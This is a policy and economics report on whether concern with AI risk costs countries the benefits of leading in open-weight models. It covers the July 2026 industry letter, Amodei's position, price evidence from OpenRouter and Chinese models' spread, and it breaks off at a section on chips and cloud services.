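# Does a Focus on AI Risk Neglect the Benefits of Leading in Open-Source AI?

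## The dispute and its terms

Open-source artificial intelligence, in the everyday sense, means AI models that their developers publish for anyone to download, run and change. Other developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Since about 2023, politicians, companies and researchers have argued over how much governments should encourage developers to publish their models. Some critics say that governments and laboratories preoccupied with the dangers of AI are giving up the economic and strategic gains of leading in open models. Others answer that nobody can take back a model once it is published, and that leading is worth little if the models spread dangerous capabilities.

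The argument became a public fight in the United States in July 2026. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), traced the fight to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American systems in performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, and much of the American technology industry opposed the idea.

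### What developers publish

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model answers well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, to change what it does well or what it refuses to do. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

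Developers can release AI models to varying degrees. The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reprinted a scale of openness by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. At the closed end, a developer keeps the model for internal research, as Google then did with PaLM. Further along, the developer keeps the weights but lets the public use the model through a website, or lets programmers connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API), as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The next models on the scale, such as Meta's OPT, have downloadable weights. The open end includes models like BLOOM, whose makers disclosed much more about how they built them. On Solaiman's scale, greater openness reduces the developer's control over risk but increases outsiders' ability to audit the model.

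The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most for the argument about risk. A developer who runs the model can monitor how people use it, change it and cut people off, but can do none of this once they have downloaded the weights. In this report, a model is therefore closed if people can use it only through its developer's own service or hosts the developer has licensed, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, whether or not the code and training data are public.

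"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", at least for engineers. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes a strict and a loose usage. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, sets one of the strictest tests. People must be free to use, study, modify and redistribute the model, and, according to Frank, its data and training method must also be public. In the loose usage, a model is open source if users can download the weights and run them at no charge. Frank defends the loose usage. He argues that most users get the savings and the freedom to customise without needing to rebuild the model, and that most customers treat the two terms as the same anyway.

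In policy debate, "open-source AI" nearly always means open-weight models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told US senators in 2023 that "open source" was a bit of a misnomer for such models. The phrase normally brings to mind small developers who improve code quickly, whereas the senators were asking about very large companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then release it. The Lords committee avoided the phrase and wrote "open access" instead.

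### Three meanings of leadership

Nearly everyone in the dispute wants their own country to lead in AI, but they do not all want the same thing.

People often use "leading" to mean having the most capable model. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, and it currently consists of closed models from American companies. Hedlin says that open-weight models generally trail the best of these but that the gap is narrowing.

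Open-model leadership, by contrast, means that developers elsewhere adopt a country's open models and build on them. China is ahead by this measure. All the capable open-weight models Hedlin lists (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8) are Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, complains that American officials are racing for the frontier and missing a second race, over diffusion, in which African developers choose models based on price, accessibility and how much agency they retain. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

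Leadership can also mean influence over the standards and tools that everyone else uses. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned the Lords committee that Britain would lose its say in international talks on standards if it failed to become a hub for building and using AI. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, observes that two developers can use the same open model to build a scam-call operation or a nurse-advice line. The difference lies in the harness, the layer of software around the model that determines what it can access, remember and act on. Krikorian thinks power is moving into that layer. If so, a country could supply the world's most popular open models and still have little control over how people use them.

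A country can have any one of these without the others. Evidence that Chinese models are spreading through Africa does not show that the United States is losing the frontier, and an excellent closed model from California does not address Munga's point. In much of their dispute, Amodei and the defenders of open models are likewise arguing about different things.

### Where the charge comes from

In Britain, the Lords committee made an early and careful version of the complaint on 2 February 2024, when it reported that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It based this largely on a series of government announcements. In April 2023 ministers promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop British capability faster and encourage the adoption of safe models. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect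 its role in evaluating risk, and in November they announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. Over the same months they disbanded the AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

Officials disputed this reading. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work had stayed balanced regardless of the public rhetoric, and the committee found several programmes on adoption and fairness that supported her claim. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the advisory bodies had been disbanded for the sake of agility. The record is good evidence that ministers' attention had shifted, but weaker evidence that all other work had stopped.

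The committee wanted ministers to shift their focus towards opportunity. It thought Britain would otherwise fall behind competitors and come to depend on a few foreign technology firms. It also thought opportunity and safety were linked, because a country needs thriving companies and universities to attract and keep the people who do safety work. The same report recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, so the committee was not calling for less safety.

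The committee was more cautious about open models than people who cite it might expect. It urged care with the arguments on both sides, noting that open models offer access and competition but may let dangerous capabilities spread beyond control, while closed models offer control but may concentrate power. It asked the government to make competition an explicit policy aim without backing either kind of model, avoid stifling low-risk open providers, and review the security implications quickly. Camrose said that if open models could stay frozen at their existing level, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he was worried about the next generation. The report therefore supports a complaint about neglected opportunities in AI as a whole, but using it to show that safety policy lost Britain a lead in open-source AI overstates its findings.

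Frank later made the complaint about open models in particular, arguing that a "dominant, risk-focused view", as the essay's introduction calls it, threatens to bring on restrictive regulation. Frank regards this view as a niche one within Silicon Valley that has come to dominate political debate as if most experts shared it. Frank fears that legislators will respond with outright bans above some level of capability, or with a licensing regime, which would in effect close all models. These are harms Frank expects from future rules, and the essay does little to settle whether existing laws and policies already hold open developers back.

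### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies, investors and associations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter hosted on Microsoft's website. It is the fullest statement of the industry's case. The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and argue that the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They say people will judge American leadership by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, "not by one frontier AI model".

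The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They say that competition among many developers, and among the sellers of cloud computing, chips and applications, drives down costs, and that open models let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its flaws and build protections.

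The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject prohibition because, they argue, attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength. They ask policymakers for computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and urge them to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

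The letter contains no figures, and its comparison with software is weaker where it matters most for safety. A programmer can find a flaw by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The Lords committee noted that even developers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to an output. Outsiders who have the weights can run useful tests that a closed service would not allow, but the history of open-source software cannot show that they will find the dangerous flaws, or that a repair will reach copies already downloaded.

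Nvidia's launch copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that it was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

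Whether a company signed the letter is weak evidence of how it views the risk. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Microsoft and Google had told the Lords committee that they generally supported open technologies, but that openly available powerful models posed security risks serious enough to call for more guardrails. These positions are consistent with the letter, which admits the risks and objects only to premature restriction. Commercial interest does not distinguish the sides either, since laboratories that sell closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, as Axios noted, and many of the signatories build on open models or sell the computing power that runs them.

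### Amodei's warning and Anthropic's position

Krikorian dates the fight to Amodei's appearance before Congress almost exactly three years earlier. On 25 July 2023, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Amodei told senators that the scaling of open-source models was "going down a very dangerous path". People who repeat that remark usually leave out its qualifications. Amodei called open source a good thing in most scientific fields, saw room for small and medium-sized open AI models, and judged the risks of those released so far to be relatively limited. He was concerned about frontier models two or three years on, and above all about their use in biology. A company that controls its model can monitor use, revoke a user's access and change what the model is willing to do. Amodei thought there might be ways to release weights so that the guardrails were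 harder to remove, but he called this a much harder problem and wanted senators to challenge the advocates of open release to solve it.

Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access comes from the service contract, so a laboratory can use it only against its own customers, and the people Amodei feared were never customers. Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are also outside the reach of American law. This reply is strong where a comparable open model already exists. It is much weaker where a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can, because anyone who wants that capability must either steal the weights or become a customer, whose access the laboratory can revoke.

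Amodei restated the position in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the letter. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei's first worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Leadership in this sense means having the most powerful models, whereas the letter's signatories mean having the most widely adopted ones. The second worry is that models will be misused in cyberattacks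 or biological attacks, or will not reliably act as their makers intend. Amodei thinks open-weights models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones.

Anthropic supports three measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's;
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

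Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including what it says about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but disagreed about safety. Amodei rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to put in place. The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they said without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

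Frank counts Anthropic as a leading opponent of open models, and Anthropic denies wanting a ban. Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic does not specify in its statement what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. If the developer could not then publish the model, mandatory testing would effectively ban it, which is close to the licensing regime that Frank fears. If nearly every open model passed, the rule would require little of open developers beyond the testing itself. The disagreement therefore depends on how many models would fail, and for what reasons.

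### The charge as four premises

The complaint that a focus on risk neglects the benefits of open-model leadership runs several claims together. Each of them can be checked against evidence:

1. Governments and laboratories attend mainly to the risks of AI.
2. This attention holds back the development of open models.
3. A country that leads in open models gains large benefits from doing so.
4. Those benefits outweigh the risk that open release adds, or else pursuing them does not conflict with reducing that risk.

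Any one of the premises can be false even if the others are true. The Lords committee made a reasonable case that British ministers focused mainly on risk in 2023, but a government can talk about little besides safety without passing any rule that affects open developers. Open development may also lag for reasons unrelated to safety. Hedlin mentions American open-weight laboratories that struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. And open models may be very valuable, but leading in them may add little because most of the gain goes to the people who use them, whatever their country.

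The last premise can also be true of one model and false of another. Amodei and the signatories disagree about the most capable models, not those too weak to do serious harm. Their disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from free access, what people can already do with other tools, and whether anyone can build safeguards that still work once the weights are public.

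## How open models create economic value, and who receives it

A country can gain from leading in open models only if somebody finds the models valuable. Economists have measured in some detail the effect of open models on prices, one of the benefits claimed in the letter of July 2026. The evidence for the other claimed benefits, such as control of data and independence from a single supplier, comes mainly from customers' own accounts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, says there are few studies of the wider economic impact.

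### Prices and competing hosts

A company that builds software on a language model usually pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The developer of a closed model sets the price per token. Hosts, the companies that sell access to an open-weight model, all offer the same weights, so they have to compete on price, speed and reliability.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of open and closed models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 hosts, the companies that run the models, in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, although 137 had only one. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a composite of standard tests. Closed models can also have several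 hosts, but those hosts do not compete on price in the same way. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that all five hosts of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price in 2025.

The discount depends heavily on the models compared. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that, at July 2026 list prices, the median open model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper.

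Licences can also limit the competition. Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory that makes Kimi K3, lets any company use the weights internally. But a business whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model. Large hosts therefore cannot undercut Moonshot without its consent, and the price of Kimi K3 may stay above the cost of running it.

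### Control over the model and its data

Mark Austin, a vice-president at AT&T, explained in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* that the American telecoms company fine-tuned a model for its own work because most large language models knew too little about its industry. According to Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, the company trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 400 billion tokens of telecoms text. Access to the model's weights was enough for this fine-tuning, but it may not be enough for a thorough audit or repair, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out.

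In a survey for Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI, developers ranked privacy with cost as a top reason for choosing a model. A company that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to send its documents to anyone, but if it pays a host to run the model, it has to trust the host with them much as it would trust OpenAI or Anthropic. Running the model privately also costs money. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which is otherwise favourable to open models, acknowledges that some companies will have to add their own security and data protections.

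Open weights also protect customers when a supplier drops a model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that developers stop serving a version after a median of sixteen months. Few OpenRouter customers would notice, because a version's share of revenue has fallen to a fortieth of its peak by the time its developer announces the retirement, about eleven months after launch. These customers can switch models by editing one line of code. A company that has spent months checking a model's behaviour before relying on it takes longer to switch, so a permanent copy of the weights could be worth a good deal to it, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

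### The $24.8 billion estimate

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated the saving from lower prices. Nagle is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist. Yue works at Georgia Tech. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They then matched the models to their scores on tests of PhD-level science, programming and general knowledge, and to ratings from people who compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

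Weighted by use, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. They scored about 90% as well on the science test, yet customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one.

They then calculated what would have happened if customers had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model with a higher test score and a lower price, and if they found one, they assumed all the closed model's use moved to it. Several open models often qualified, so they repeated the calculation choosing the best performer, the cheapest and the best value. On average, prices would have fallen by 70.7% and test scores would have risen by 14.3%. Customers would have saved between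 57.4% and 80.0% of what they spent, with a median of 70.6%.

To extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue used a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures to project that customers worldwide would spend $35.1 billion on this kind of access in 2025. Multiplying that by 70.6% gives $24.8 billion. Other ways of sizing the market and choosing the replacements gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

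OpenRouter handles at most about 1% of that market, so the larger figure depends on whether everyone else buys as its customers do. Nagle and Yue think their estimate is conservative, because people who choose a service that makes switching easy are probably more willing than most to try open models. But OpenRouter's list prices do not reflect the discounts that large companies negotiate on closed models. Those companies would save less by switching, which biases the estimate upward.

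The $24.8 billion is also money that customers could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue separately estimated what open models were already worth. If the models had vanished, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year for the cheapest closed models of equal quality. This second figure is small partly because few people used open models, and partly because they could have moved to good, cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. Nagle and Yue accept that some customers counted in the larger estimate could also have saved money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model. The larger estimate therefore measures how much customers overspent by choosing the wrong model, and only part of that is a benefit of openness.

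### Whether the replacements are as good

Every replacement in the calculation had a better test score than the model it replaced, but customers may have reasons to stay with closed models that the tests don't measure. Nagle and Yue suggest that closed models may be safer or invent fewer facts, that an established supplier gives customers somebody to hold liable, and that teams have tuned their instructions to one model and would have to start again with another. They also suggest that many customers have not heard about the newer open models, or wrongly believe that using one exposes their data. The study's data cannot separate these explanations. The $24.8 billion exists if customers stay out of habit, but much of it does not if they stay because closed models are better in ways the tests miss.

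Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that customers appear willing to pay several times more for a fairly modest improvement in capability. They used OpenRouter data from February 2024 to May 2026 to estimate how a model's share of tokens depends on its price and test results. A model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the share, other things equal. Their price coefficient of 0.69 implies that a model at a sixth of the price gets about 3.4 times the share (6 to the power of 0.69), so a sixfold discount makes up for a capability gap of a little under half a standard deviation. They warn that the price coefficient may be too low, because expensive models may have advantages they could not measure.

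Demirer and colleagues found that programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, does not need the smartest model. Carey (2026) noted in *Mozilla Report* that closed models still lead on reasoning and complex multi-step work. The 70% saving is therefore more plausible for routine work than for a company's hardest problems.

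### What a firm might save

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on closed models and moves a quarter of that work to open models at a sixth of the price. The work it moves used to cost $250,000 and now costs about $42,000, so the firm saves about $208,000. If it moves 80% of the work, it saves about $667,000. The result changes a lot with the discount:

| Price of the open model compared with the closed one | Saving if 25% of spending moves | Saving if 80% of spending moves |
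|---|---|---|
| One-tenth (Demirer and colleagues, at equal test scores) | $225,000 | $720,000 |
| One-sixth (Nagle and Yue, weighted by use) | $208,000 | $667,000 |
| 85% (Tunguz, median open model near the frontier) | $38,000 | $120,000 |

These are savings before any other costs. If the move requires one extra engineer, at $200,000 a year including overheads, the $208,000 saving falls to $8,000 and the $667,000 saving to $467,000. A weaker model may also need more attempts. If it uses twice as many tokens to finish the same work, the firm that moves a quarter of its spending saves $167,000 instead of $208,000.

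Switching models in the middle of a task has a less obvious cost. Providers cache, or store, text that a model has already processed, and Austin told Fierce Network that rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price. A different model has no cached copy, so it must first read the text at full price. Suppose reading a long conversation with a closed model costs $1 the first time and 10 cents after that, and an open model is a sixth of the price, or about 17 cents for the first reading. If the firm needs only one more answer, staying with the closed model costs less. If it needs two or more, switching costs less, provided the open model's host offers the same discount for cached text.

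Running the largest open models in-house is a much bigger commitment. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD, which fitted them onto eight of its MI355X accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, also describes eight accelerators as the easiest set-up. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, and the cloud company Hyperstack explains that the model runs more efficiently when many chips share a very fast connection. Moonshot has not published a minimum, according to the hosting company Northflank, though some accounts treat 64 as one. Most small firms cannot afford even eight top-end accelerators, so they will buy access to Kimi K3 from a host, which gives them the low price but not the privacy of running it themselves.

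Hosts also face rising costs. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and memory makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's parts. Hosts whose margins are thin because of competition can absorb little of this increase.

Closed models are getting cheaper too. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. The fall came from new models that offered more for the same money, as sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. At that rate, a customer who keeps upgrading would match a sixfold discount in about seventeen months. The wait may be longer for someone who buys only closed models, because the index covers open and closed models together.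 But a firm that compares today's open models with the closed model it chose last year will overstate how much an open model would save it.

### AT&T's experience

The example can be compared with AT&T, whose managers have given figures for open models' share of its AI use. That use grew from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to 45 billion in 2026. Austin expects open models to handle 25% to 40% of the tokens in 2026 and wants to reach 65% to 70%. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, has given a longer-term aim of 70% to 80%, according to iTiger's *AT&T Doesn't Fear the 'Token Future'*, which reposted a news interview. The 25% case above is therefore close to what a keen adopter manages now, and the 80% case is at the top of what it hopes to reach.

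These are shares of tokens, whereas the example used shares of spending. AT&T starts with its older uses. It reasons that open models trail the frontier by six to ten months, so they should have caught up with any closed model it adopted more than a year ago. Those uses account for about 25% of its tokens, but may be a smaller share of its bill if the company uses the newest and most expensive models for the hardest work.

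Markus (2026) wrote in *The Tokenomics Equation* that AT&T was reducing AI costs by "as much as 90%". Markus credits this maximum saving to software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, which can be a closed one. AT&T has also found seven uses that do not need a language model, because an older kind of program can sort the cases into categories. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reported that quality fell by only 2%. All these figures come from AT&T, which has not published its total bill, so nobody outside the company can work out how much open models alone have saved it.

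AT&T is also unusually well equipped for the change because its data science team builds its own routing software and trains its own models. Mozilla found that 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% have put them into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, the firm that ran the survey, blamed the gap more on missing tools and support than on the quality of the models.

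### Why so much use brings in so little revenue

Mozilla reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Lower prices explain most of the gap. If customers buy 80 tokens from closed models at $6 each and 20 from open models at $1 each, open models account for $20 of the $500 spent, or 4%.

That calculation assumes open models have a fifth of use, but Mozilla's headline figure is a third. With a third of the tokens at a sixth of the price, open models would earn nearly 8% of revenue. To earn only 4%, they would have to cost a twelfth as much as closed ones. Mozilla's two headline numbers probably come from different periods, and the 4% most likely belongs with a fifth of use. Nagle and Yue found that open models had 20.67% of OpenRouter's tokens and 4.18% of its revenue in mid-2025, and the Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, gives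 20% and 4%.

Both usage shares are now out of date for OpenRouter. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put open models at 69.1% of the tokens there that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, they would account for about 27% of spending. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so these figures are weak evidence about companies with long contracts.

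*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that closed models attract the more valuable tasks and open models the cheap, high-volume ones. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so a developer who publishes a model and charges very little for it cannot count on volume to make up for the low price.

Even the 4% overstates what the makers of open models receive. When an independent host sells access to DeepSeek's model, the customer pays the host, and DeepSeek may get nothing. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate what openness is worth to the companies that choose it. It concludes that short-term benefits cover less than half of current costs, and that companies publish their models mainly for longer-term reasons. If those reasons weaken, a company may stop publishing,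 whatever its view of the risks.

Customers therefore receive most of the value, as lower bills. Hosting companies and chip sellers earn something when the models are run. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the essayist Artzi suspects that others are paying part of the cost. If Chinese laboratories trained their models on the outputs of closed American ones, the American laboratories paid for some of the development. If the Chinese state subsidises the work, Chinese taxpayers are paying too, though Artzi admits that the extent of the subsidy is hard to know. If the suspicion is right, part of today's discount is a transfer to customers from those laboratories and taxpayers, and it may not last.

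### The precedent of open-source software

Open-source software has a longer record and shows a similar gap between its worth to users and what anyone earns from it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses the code had to write its own version, the total cost would be about $8.8 trillion. The larger figure assumes that companies would rebuild everything separately, but in practice many would share, buy a commercial product or do without. It is best read as a sign that free copying greatly multiplies the code's value, not as an estimate of the income open-source developers could have collected.

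There is also some evidence that taking part in open-source projects helps a country produce new technology companies. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (2023), by Nataliya Langburd Wright, Frank Nagle and Shane Greenstein, compared countries and found that when people in a country contributed more on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the country had more new technology companies the following year. The study used a statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence. It also found that open source added to a country's existing advantages rather than replacing them, so a country short of skills or capital should expect a smaller benefit.

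Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro (2025) reported in *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* that the United States is home to 65% of venture-backed open-source companies, about twice its share of software companies in general. One author works for a firm that invests in such companies. The comparison also does not show whether open source made the American industry strong or a strong industry produced open-source companies.

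The parallel between open-source software and AI is weaker for making models than for building on them. Thousands of people can contribute to a piece of software, but Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company. Most people who take part in open AI adapt models or write software around them, which they can do from anywhere. *Beyond the Binary* reports that GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and that contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America surged. Few of those contributors live in a country that makes a leading model.

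### Gains from use and gains from leading

The benefits described so far go to whoever uses a good open model, wherever its makers are. American businesses already get them from Chinese models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks companies' spending. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. A firm in Ohio saves as much by using Kimi K3 as it would by using an equally good model from California at the same price. The $24.8 billion estimate is based largely on such cases, since many of the open models that Nagle and Yue used as replacements were Chinese.

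When a customer saves a dollar by switching from a closed model to an open one, the seller of the closed model loses a dollar of revenue. The leading sellers are American, so when the customer is American too, much of the saving is a transfer within the US economy. The United States still gains if lower prices let companies build things they could not otherwise afford, but that gain is smaller than the saving. A country that sells no closed models doesn't lose this revenue, so cheap open models may do more for countries that are far behind in AI than for the United States.

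Leadership still has some value. Some customers care who made a model. Austin said that AT&T had looked at all the options but had focused mostly on American ones, so its savings depend on companies such as Google and Nvidia continuing to publish good models. Users everywhere also depend on new releases. They can keep an old model forever, but Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks as better ones arrive. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, American firms would still have Kimi K3 but would soon want something better. A country with its own developers of open models has some protection against losing foreign releases. The value of that protection depends on how likely those releases are to stop and how quickly someone else could replace them, and the estimates of what users save don't measure either.

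## How leading in open models might turn into national power

Users get most of the value of an open model, wherever they live. A country that leads in making open models therefore gains power only if it gets something that foreign users don't. Advocates of open-model leadership have suggested several possibilities: developers who stay with the country's tools, buyers for its chips and cloud services, influence over technical standards and over what models tell people, goodwill abroad, and a supply of AI for its own government that no foreign company can cut off. All but the last depend on foreigners adopting the models. Many are doing so, though nobody knows exactly how many.

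### How far Chinese models have spread

The most quoted figures are download counts from Hugging Face. *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, a Just Security essay written during the 2026 dispute, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads there over a year and that China has overtaken the United States in both monthly and total downloads. But these counts measure how often files are copied, not how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the total, while an automated test that downloads the same model every night adds 365 a year.

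A strong model does not always attract downloads, either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In its first month, it had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had in its own first month. American developers can evidently still attract more downloads than Chinese ones when they release open models.

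Another common measure is the number of derivative models, which people make by modifying a published model. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen in March 2026, the most for any family on Hugging Face. Other counts are more than 113,000 and, in the Just Security essay, more than 200,000. The highest count probably includes anything labelled as related to Qwen, while the lower ones probably include only models that have Qwen listed as their parent. All the counts include student experiments that nobody uses and leave out versions that companies keep private.

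OpenRouter's data come closer to measuring work done. *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of the marketplace's weekly tokens on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Use of open models there has grown a lot since, so the Chinese share is probably higher now. The Chinese models' share of spending is much smaller. 13% of the tokens would bring in only 2.4% of the money at a sixth of the usual price.

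None of these measures includes private use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without buyers ever learning where the model came from. The investigators had to ask companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for documents and briefings.

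Developers who choose open models clearly favor those from Chinese laboratories. It is much less certain how much of the world's AI work runs on these Chinese models, or how much money they bring in.

### Developers' habits and tools

An open model attracts developers, who add to the tools, documentation and habits around it. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* argues that Chinese cloud platforms, chipmakers and engineering services can profit from this even if the model's maker earns nothing from downloads. USCC describes a similar loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption.

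However, the developer of an open model gets only part of the feedback in this loop. A company that runs a closed service can see how customers use it, but Alibaba can't see how a firm in Nairobi uses Qwen on its own machines. Alibaba can study the derivative models that people publish, but competitors such as Google can study them too.

Habit also ties developers to a model less than it tied them to earlier software. Many hosts, and programs such as vLLM, accept requests in a format introduced by OpenAI, a closed developer, so switching models can be quick. The format has become one of the industry's most widely copied conventions, which has made it easier to leave OpenAI. Lock-in is more plausible once a company has fine-tuned a model, tested it and built it into several products. Replacing the model can then take months, as the chairmen of the two House committees warn.

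Policy Circle compares China's approach to Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away, and treats Android as proof that free software can secure commercial power elsewhere. But much of Google's power came from the app store, maps and other services that phone makers wanted and Google did not give away. Chinese manufacturers have long sold Android phones in China without these services. When American sanctions cut Huawei off from them in 2019, it could still use the open code, but its new phones became much harder to sell abroad. By this precedent, a country gets leverage from open models only if it also controls something scarce that people need to use them.

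### Chips and cloud services

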